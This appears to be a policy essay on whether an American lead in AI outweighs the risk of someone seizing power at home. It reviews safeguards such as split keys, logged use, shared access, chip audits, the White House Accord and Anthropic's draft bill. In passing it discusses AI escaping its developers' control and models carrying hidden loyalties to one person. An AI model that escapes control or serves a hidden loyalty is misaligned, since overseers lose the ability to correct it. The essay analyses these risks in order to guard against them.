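Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger from China. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that a country gains little power from a new technology until its businesses and armed forces learn to use it, which usually takes decades. Electricity, for instance, changed armies slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics. China has also been slower than the United States to adopt some technologies it is good at making. It has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

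Ding also doubts that Chinese parity in AI would spread autocracy. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear to the earlier American belief that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not make China, Russia or Iran democratic, and Yoo and Mueller see little reason to expect Chinese technology to make governments authoritarian.

There is good evidence that the Chinese government uses AI for repression, most extensively in Xinjiang. Anthropic says that Chinese exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. But these governments already wanted to stifle dissent. Any estimate of how much further repression would spread if China's models were as good as America's is a matter of judgement.

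The Gulf War may also be a misleading precedent. The United States had an even greater military advantage over the Taliban, yet it withdrew after twenty years in Afghanistan and the Taliban returned to power. Better weapons can destroy an army quickly, but controlling a country has so far taken many people and the will to keep them there.

These doubts are reasons to expect less harm from both the foreign danger and the one at home. If armies adopt AI slowly, a president can't soon replace soldiers with robots, and an American dictator would have as much trouble controlling foreign countries as a Chinese one. Ding accepts that self-improving AI could spread faster than earlier technologies, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide to either danger.

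### Will the leading democracy stay one?

Rich, long-established democracies have very rarely collapsed. This is the best evidence that the chance of a seizure of power is low, but it comes from a time when a would-be dictator needed thousands of people to cooperate. If AI removes that need, this evidence will be much weaker.

The value of an American lead also depends on no one seizing power in the United States while it lasts. If the chance of a seizure is 0.2% a year, it adds up to about 4% over 20 years and 18% over a century. China's government is already autocratic, which is a strong argument for preferring an American lead, but the argument weakens the longer the lead is supposed to last.

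Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a shared AGI project. The gap supports Forethought's preference for a coalition of democracies. But almost a third is still a lot, and survey answers are weak evidence of how soldiers, judges and officials would behave during a coup.

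In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives several reasons to expect the danger at home to grow. He points out that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to restrain, and that the laws limiting government power don't anticipate what AI can do.

For example, Amodei says it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation held in public. Such recordings would once have been nearly useless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. Amodei wants new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent such abuse. In June he also proposed that anyone facing government action should have AI at least as capable as any the government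 uses against them.

Limits like these would lower b, but a country can pursue a lead without adopting them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* pointed out that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that its products could help strengthen autocracy at home. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic a few weeks later. This is only one dispute, but it suggests that a government can want the strongest AI and still resist limits on its use.

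### Which regime would be easier to remove?

The harm a regime does depends on how long it lasts as well as how harsh it is. A regime with a 5% chance of ending each year lasts 20 years on average, while one with a 1% chance lasts 100. If a foreign autocracy and a domestic one were equally harsh, but the foreign one had the 5% chance and the domestic one the 1% chance, the domestic one would do five times as much harm on average. That would be enough to reverse the result of the four-to-one example.

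Americans would have some advantages in removing a dictator. They are used to elections, and they have state governments and courts that could organise resistance. A new regime would also need time to take control of these institutions, whereas the Chinese Communist Party has had more than 75 years to take control of China's.

On the other hand, if the leading democracy became a dictatorship, its people would get much less help from abroad. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and military rule in Japan, but probably no foreign army could defeat a country that was far ahead in AI. Autocracies that are behind in AI would be more exposed to outside pressure, and Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. A dictatorship in the leading state might also stop supporting dissidents abroad.

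A domestic dictatorship with a long lead in AI would probably be harder to remove than a foreign one that was behind. If China had the long lead instead, its government might be just as hard to remove. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect AI to eliminate the main causes of earlier dictatorships' downfall. Their prediction is about AI systems that don't exist yet, since every current dictatorship still depends on human enforcers.

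### How should everyone else count?

Almost four in five people live in neither the United States nor China. Both governments are foreign to them, so the choice between "foreign" abuse and a seizure of power "at home" looks different to them.

| Who has a long lead | Americans | People in China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, still a democracy | Can vote their leaders out | Live under an autocracy that is behind | Depend on leaders whom only Americans can remove |
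| The United States, after a seizure | Cannot vote their leaders out | Live under an autocracy that is behind | Depend on leaders whom no voters can remove |
| China | Can vote their leaders out, but are less secure | Live under an autocracy that is ahead | Depend on leaders whom no voters can remove |
| Neither | Can vote their leaders out, unless someone seizes power | Live under an autocracy with an equal rival | Can turn to the other power |

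For everyone else, the second and third outcomes are almost equally bad. If one of the two countries will dominate anyway, securing American AI helps them, because in the starting example it makes domination by an autocracy 3 percentage points less likely. If neither would otherwise dominate, a long American lead mainly takes away their choice between two suppliers. They therefore have more reason than Americans to want a balance of power. Amodei warns that a balance might leave several autocracies, each repressing its own people without fear of the others. That would be terrible for those people, but it wouldn't put the whole world under one ruler.

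A democracy can also treat foreigners badly, because they don't vote in it. Britain and France ruled large empires while their citizens elected parliaments, and the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, warns that whoever controls the AI supply chain could threaten other countries' economic security and sovereignty, especially the EU's. The export order of June 2026 gave that warning some support, since it cut off allies along with everyone else.

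Some people would object to a lasting lead even if the leader behaved well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, whether or not they ever do. By this standard, if America could interfere in other countries at will, it would wrong them even if it treated them generously. Someone who cares only about how people's lives go would see no harm until America used that power.

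Supporters of a lead make promises to other countries. Amodei wants the coalition to share AI's economic benefits among its members, admit any country that meets its standards and leave each in charge of its own affairs. But his plan also deliberately disadvantages countries that stay outside. Forethought would give countries outside the leading project major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, but would be reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Neither plan explains how a country could hold a dominant leader to these promises.

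Forethought also argues that avoiding a dictator matters much more than including every country. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while moving from 100 million to 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. Forethought uses this comparison to measure the diversity of moral views, and the first 100 million people may well hold most of those views. But if what matters is how many people have a say, the second step is larger, because it adds 7.9 billion people and the first adds only 100 million. Choosing between these measures is a moral judgement.

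### Losing control, or starting a war

A race for the lead could also end in disasters that the test leaves out. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark calls the plan for a democratic lead a "suicide race". He thinks companies will learn to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides lose if either builds it. This objection would hold even if the American government were perfectly trustworthy.

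Tegmark proposes that the United States and China develop only "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Each country would adopt safety standards in its own interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft, and would not allow AGI until its makers had shown they could control it. The two could then press other countries to follow.

A reader commenting on the essay suggests that the disagreement is about whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarianism is the greater danger. The reader guesses that Amodei puts the chance of authoritarianism without intervention at 50% to 75%, and gives his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 5% to 25%.

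Loss of control could easily decide the comparison. Suppose it would be ten times as bad as foreign abuse, or 1,000 units. If racing for a lead raised its chance by 1 percentage point, expected harm would rise by 10 units, more than the 4 units gained by preventing foreign abuse. If a long lead instead gave the leader time to work on safety and lowered the chance by 1 percentage point, expected harm would fall by 10 units. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner expect a lead to help, while Tegmark expects the race for it to make things worse. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and cites a theoretical model in which adding competitors can raise or lower the danger, depending on how capable they are.

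The prospect of a lasting lead could also start a war. Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project's facilities. In one of Barak's scenarios, the American government responds to a terrorist attack by restricting new models to national security and the companies' own research. Rumours spread about what these models can do, and China starts a secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and attacks. Barak thinks a chain of events like this is more likely than a disaster with a single cause.

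Barak nevertheless wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead. He favors narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks, and he puts more weight on building computing power and energy supplies than on holding China back. Such a lead would still strengthen anyone who seized the American government, but it wouldn't require keeping the best models from most Americans.

### Terrorists and criminals

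The *Lock down the labs* chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* names North Korea as a country that could steal an American model, and argues that securing model weights matters even apart from national competition. According to American intelligence, North Korea has a biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner fears that stolen AI could remove that limit, and that terrorists might get biological weapons too.

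Some of the evidence for this danger is direct. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. An MIT study found that 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. It is much less certain how many people would attempt such an attack. Amodei thinks many violent individuals may lack the patience, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

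Let c be the amount by which security lowers the chance of such an attack and T the harm it would do. The test becomes

a × F + c × T > b × D

If c is half a point and T is twice the foreign harm, the break-even domestic harm in the starting example rises from four times the foreign harm to five times. This benefit shrinks once an open-weight model can give terrorists the same help, because they can download that model instead of having to steal one.

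Stopping terrorists and criminals also requires much less than a national lead. The weights must be secure against theft by these groups, wherever the model is, but the United States doesn't have to stay a year ahead of China or hide its models' abilities from Congress. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

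## Can models be secured while control is shared?

A company can keep a model's weights secret and still let legislators use the model, auditors test it and the public read about what it can do. Several proposals build on this, many of them from Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They restrain different people, and often the person a measure is meant to restrain can also abolish it.

### Several developers under one security standard

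The government could leave frontier AI to competing companies and make each of them as secure as a single national project would be. Amodei would require companies to meet strong standards for protecting weights, test their defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers.

Competition restrains the companies, since none of them has the best AI to itself. It also restrains a president who wants exclusive use, because every company with a comparable model has to agree. If each company has an even chance of giving in, a president would succeed half the time with a single project, but only one time in eight with three companies that decide independently. In practice the companies would watch each other, so if the first one to refuse lost its government contracts, the other two would be more likely to give in.

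More companies also mean more targets for thieves, so the common standard has to be strict. Whoever certifies the companies also gains power over them, because an official could withhold the certificate from a company that had annoyed the president. A right of appeal would help, but a president who wanted a single project could still favour one company with contracts and security assistance until the others fell behind.

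In late 2026 the nearest thing to a common standard is the voluntary one that Anthropic promised in June to work towards.

### Security that binds executives and officials

Strict security can stop a chief executive, as well as a spy, from taking a private copy of a model. Forethought also wants companies to check records of each employee's use of internal models against that person's duties, because some misuse only becomes visible over many sessions. More people would have to sign off on projects that use a lot of computing power, since these are the most likely to produce a powerful model without refusals or with a well-hidden loyalty. A team of testers would regularly try to produce both kinds of model. A company could also choose not to train models without refusals.

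Engineers can build shared approval into the encryption. Suppose a company splits the key that unlocks the weights among five people, each with a 40% chance of refusing an improper order. If any three of them can unlock the weights, the order fails 32% of the time. If all five have to agree, it fails 92% of the time, but then losing one person's part of the key locks everyone out. Splitting the key also does little to control a model that is running, because its weights are already unlocked.

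These measures mostly improve security against outsiders too. They slow down research, and the records themselves are worth stealing.

Government officials are harder to restrain than company executives. The government keeps the records on a classified network, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Restraining officials would require sending copies of the records to someone outside the executive branch, such as a court or a congressional committee. A chief executive can repeal the company's own rules unless a contract, a regulator or an independent board requires them, and a president can claim a national security exemption.

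### Sharing a model without its weights

A company can keep a model on its own servers and give outsiders accounts to use it. Forethought proposes deciding who gets access to each kind of ability separately.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First those who protect critical systems, then others, with several parties monitoring use |
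| AI research | Employees from several teams, and auditors |
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, otherwise members of all political parties, auditors, company staff and foreign governments |

The trusted outsiders should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. If an ability is too dangerous to share even with them, they should at least see the records of its use. They also need computing power, because a court with one account can do much less than a president who can run a million copies of the same model.

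Sharing control restrains both the executive and the companies, but every additional user is a possible leak. If each outside user had a 0.5% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss would be about 10% with 20 users and about 63% with 200. An intruder with an account would get the model's answers but not its weights, and the company could close the account. Rival companies are riskier to include because they could use the answers for distillation, but they could still test a suspicious model if the number of questions were limited.

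A company can end Congress's and the courts' access to a frontier model by closing their accounts, and officials can end it by classifying the model. A law that gave both branches their own right to use frontier models would be harder to get around. The early access that Anthropic promised in June covers only the executive branch.

### Buying from several suppliers

If one company supplied all of an army's robots, a loyalty hidden in the robots' software could give one person control of the whole army. Forethought therefore recommends using several suppliers. It adds that the suppliers must not all use the same company's AI to design their robots, because that company could then corrupt every robot.

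The size of each supplier's share matters as much as the number of suppliers. If one of three suppliers provides 70% of the robots, it may be able to defeat the other two. Forethought also suggests having groups of robots answer to different officers and giving them a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI. Amodei would let a court or a legal review panel hold such a switch, and would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans within the United States.

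Having several suppliers mainly restrains the companies. It can weaken restraints on the executive. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, other suppliers were willing to accept terms that Anthropic refused. Forethought expected contract terms to be a strong protection because a government can't change them on its own. But the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's terms by threatening to compel the company and then blacklisting it, so this protection is weaker than Forethought expected. It would be stronger if Congress required the same limits in every contract.

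The policy weakens security because more companies have to handle military secrets. The executive can also easily undo it by citing an emergency and buying everything from one supplier.

### Disclosure

Companies could publish what their models can do, the rules they train the models to follow, and how much computing power goes to which users. Forethought wants this to include models that only the company's own staff use. Where publication would be dangerous, companies would share the information with many employees, officials and members of Congress from all major parties. Auditors would check that the company had good reasons for what it withheld.

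Figures on computing power could be particularly revealing. If a company reported that a customer it would not name had started using a fifth of its chips, members of Congress would know to ask about it. Forethought also suggests that models alert independent people when asked to help with a coup, and that the law protect human whistleblowers.

Published rules let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its makers promised. But the rules will sometimes be ambiguous, and whoever interprets them gains power. A model that follows its makers' private intentions would serve those makers, and one that always defers to a committee would let the committee seize power. Forethought has no complete solution, but it recommends testing both the rules and the models on a huge number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

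Disclosure restrains people who depend on secrecy but does little against those who act openly. It barely weakens the security of model weights, though it shows rivals what is possible. Amodei lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, all supported by Anthropic, that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. These disclosures mostly cover accidents and misuse by customers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the federal government was not publishing its own rules for frontier models.

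### Guarantees for allies

None of the measures described so far gives allies of the United States any say. Woodward and Rogoyski propose a layered strategy that includes negotiated access guarantees, running models locally, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling capacity with neighbouring countries.

A treaty guaranteeing access could require months of notice before a cut-off, or continued service for hospitals and power grids. In June, customers in allied countries had neither. No court could force the United States to keep a model running, so the treaty would restrain the American executive only to the extent that breaking it was embarrassing or expensive. The allies' chipmaking machines would give them more leverage than the treaty itself.

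Nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on a country's own computers. But if the model is a closed American one, running it there creates another place where spies could steal its weights. Open-weight models avoid this problem because their weights are already public. Woodward and Rogoyski call this option more capable and more politically exposed than people assume. The best open models are Chinese, and Washington could press its allies to give them up.

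The cost of the most advanced models at least doubles every year. At the growth rates Woodward and Rogoyski cite, ten countries that pooled equal budgets could keep up for only two to three years longer than one of them alone. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore consider it realistic for most countries to control how they run and use models, but not to train models at the leaders' pace. They add that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so a country can do a lot for its security without access to frontier AI.

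The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on supply chains. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". Allies benefit from a reliable supply of chips and minerals, but it doesn't entitle them to use any particular model.

### A project that several countries own

Allies would have more control if they owned part of the project that builds the AI. In its research note on world government, Forethought favours a coalition of democracies with fixed and weighted votes. If every country had an equal vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Votes proportional to population would be fairer at first, but after AGI a country might add enough digital citizens to take over. Fixed shares prevent this, but they could eventually become very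 unfair.

The majority required for a decision matters as much as each state's share of the votes. Suppose the leading state has 45% and its three partners have 20%, 20% and 15%.

| Votes required | Partners the leading state needs | Can the partners act without it? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Any one | Yes, if all three agree |
| Two thirds | Any two | No |

A higher voting threshold makes it harder for the leading state to misuse the AI, but it also lets that state block any limit on itself. If it held 60% of the votes under a simple majority rule, it could pass decisions without its partners.

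Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary because it expects people to be better at designing a permanent one later, with AI's help. It bases this approach on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement in which the United States held most of the votes, and the United States gave up its majority in the permanent agreement of 1973. This precedent is encouraging, but the United States had far less reason to keep control of a satellite network than it would have to keep control of superintelligence.

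Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging precedent. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb without each other's consent. By 1948 the United States had persuaded Britain to give up this veto. The bombs and factories were American, so Britain had little to bargain with. A shared AI project could reduce the risk of one member taking control in this way by spreading its data centres across several members and splitting the keys to the weights among them, though every extra site would need guarding.

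The project could concentrate power even if its members kept their promises. Its board would decide whom the AI obeys, which would matter a great deal if the project became a de facto world government, as Forethought thinks possible. Forethought also expects the home government to take over any private company that reached that position. If so, planning a multinational project early would take the place of a rushed national plan.

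### Checking chips instead of withholding them

In 2024, Belfield suggested an alternative to chip denial, which was to sell chips more widely to countries that accept inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly gives countries access to nuclear technology if they promise not to build bombs. Under Belfield's proposal, only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the best chips.

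Each chip would be listed in a register under a unique number, and inspectors would track it from factory to data centre and make random checks. Later chips might report their location or carry secure components that are hard to tamper with. This is feasible because the industry is concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

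Auditors could also send randomly chosen chips a mathematical puzzle with a short deadline. A chip that misses the deadline may be busy with an undeclared training run. Suppose a company says that 100,000 chips are idle but secretly uses 3,000 of them. If the auditors test 100, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one that is in use. The test shows only whether a chip is busy, which protects customers' privacy but could let a company pass off a secret training run as ordinary work.

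Checks of this kind restrain whoever owns the chips. They restrain the United States only if foreign inspectors can enter American data centres too, and a president might refuse that. They are also less secure than refusing to sell the chips, because a buyer can expel the inspectors and keep the chips. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002 and later tested a bomb. A chip that reports its location could also be built to stop working on command, which would give Washington a new way to cut off other countries.

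In late 2026, the American rules still rely mainly on licences, limits on quantity and tests before shipment. In the Megaspeed case, location checks could have shown whether the company's chips had gone to China.

### The White House Accord

American companies have agreed to something more modest. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI. The deadlines came in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

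| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force, and try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. The controls concern what models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they break into computer systems, so they mainly address accidents and misuse.

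The board committees might restrain a chief executive if their members are independent and see how the company uses its own models. An auditor might also notice an executive making strange requests, but only by looking at internal use, and the company chooses the auditor. The published commitments don't limit what the government does with AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, so the Accord gives the executive branch more influence over the companies without adding any restraint on the government.

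### Anthropic's leaked bill

A draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October, deals with the executive more directly. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Under the draft, no other official could suspend a model.

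*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill would let a court stop a model for 45 days. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't ask the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

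A law like this might have prevented the June export order, because the Commerce Secretary would first have had to present evidence to a judge. This assumes courts would treat a licence requirement as blocking a model, which the government would surely dispute. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience with a "capricious executive branch".

But the draft would weaken other restraints on the companies. It would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Evaluators would certify themselves and could take payment from the companies they check. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by being cheap and undemanding. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security and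 on AI that automates AI research.

The draft's grounds for blocking a model do not include hidden loyalties or usefulness for seizing power. The draft is also about stopping models, while a government that wants to seize power would rather use one. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft leaves out some things the company would like to see in law.

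### A president demands sole use of a model

Suppose an American company finishes a model that is much better at hacking and planning than any other. Before its release, the president says that foreign spies must not learn of it, and tells the company to give the model only to the president's office, keep no records of its use and tell nobody.

| Measure already in place | Effect on the demand |
|---|---|
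| Several developers | Slows it. The president has to make the same demand of every company that catches up. |
| Logged use and shared approval | Slows it. Several employees have to help set up unrecorded access, and any of them can object. |
| Access for Congress, courts and auditors | Slows it most. The president has to take the model away from people who already use it. |
| Several government suppliers | Fails. The president can still have sole use of the best model. |
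| Disclosure | Slows it if the company had to report the model earlier. Fails if the president can classify the report. |
| Guarantees for allies | Fails. A guarantee would probably cover only models already on sale. |
| Multinational project | Slows it if the partners hold votes and keys. Fails if all the computers and keys are in the United States. |
| Chip checks | Fails. They show that chips are busy, but not for whom. |
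| White House Accord | Mostly fails. An auditor might notice, but nobody has to act on the findings. |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Fails if the company agrees. If it refuses, the president can't ban the model without going to court. |

The measures that slow the demand require other people to give something up or take part, so someone can object. Much depends on whether outsiders get access automatically or only after officials approve it. If members of Congress can use every new model as soon as the company's executives can, a president who wants to keep them out has to cut off their access, and they will ask why, whereas if they need approval first, the president only has to delay it.

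A company that refused could sue, but Anthropic waited from March to August for its first final ruling against the Pentagon. In the meantime, the president could threaten the company with the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. Delay would still be useful because American rivals are close behind the leading company. A few months might be enough for one of them to build a comparable model, and sole use would then require a second company to stay silent too.

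The president might also be right about the danger. A model that can break into almost any computer shouldn't go on sale the next day, and a rule against all secrecy would fail the first time such a model appeared. American law partly addresses this problem for secret operations abroad. When the president limits who hears about one, he must normally still tell eight members of Congress, who are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on its intelligence committee. A similar rule for AI could let the president restrict a model to a small group while guaranteeing that the group includes members of the opposition.

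Those eight people can't discuss what they hear with colleagues or bring in experts, and critics have long said this weakens their oversight. To oversee AI, they would need to use the model themselves, see the records of how the president's office uses it, and have a few technical staff and a judge who could hear their complaints. Perhaps 30 people would then know about the model instead of ten. That adds some risk of a leak, but none of the 30 would need a copy of the weights.
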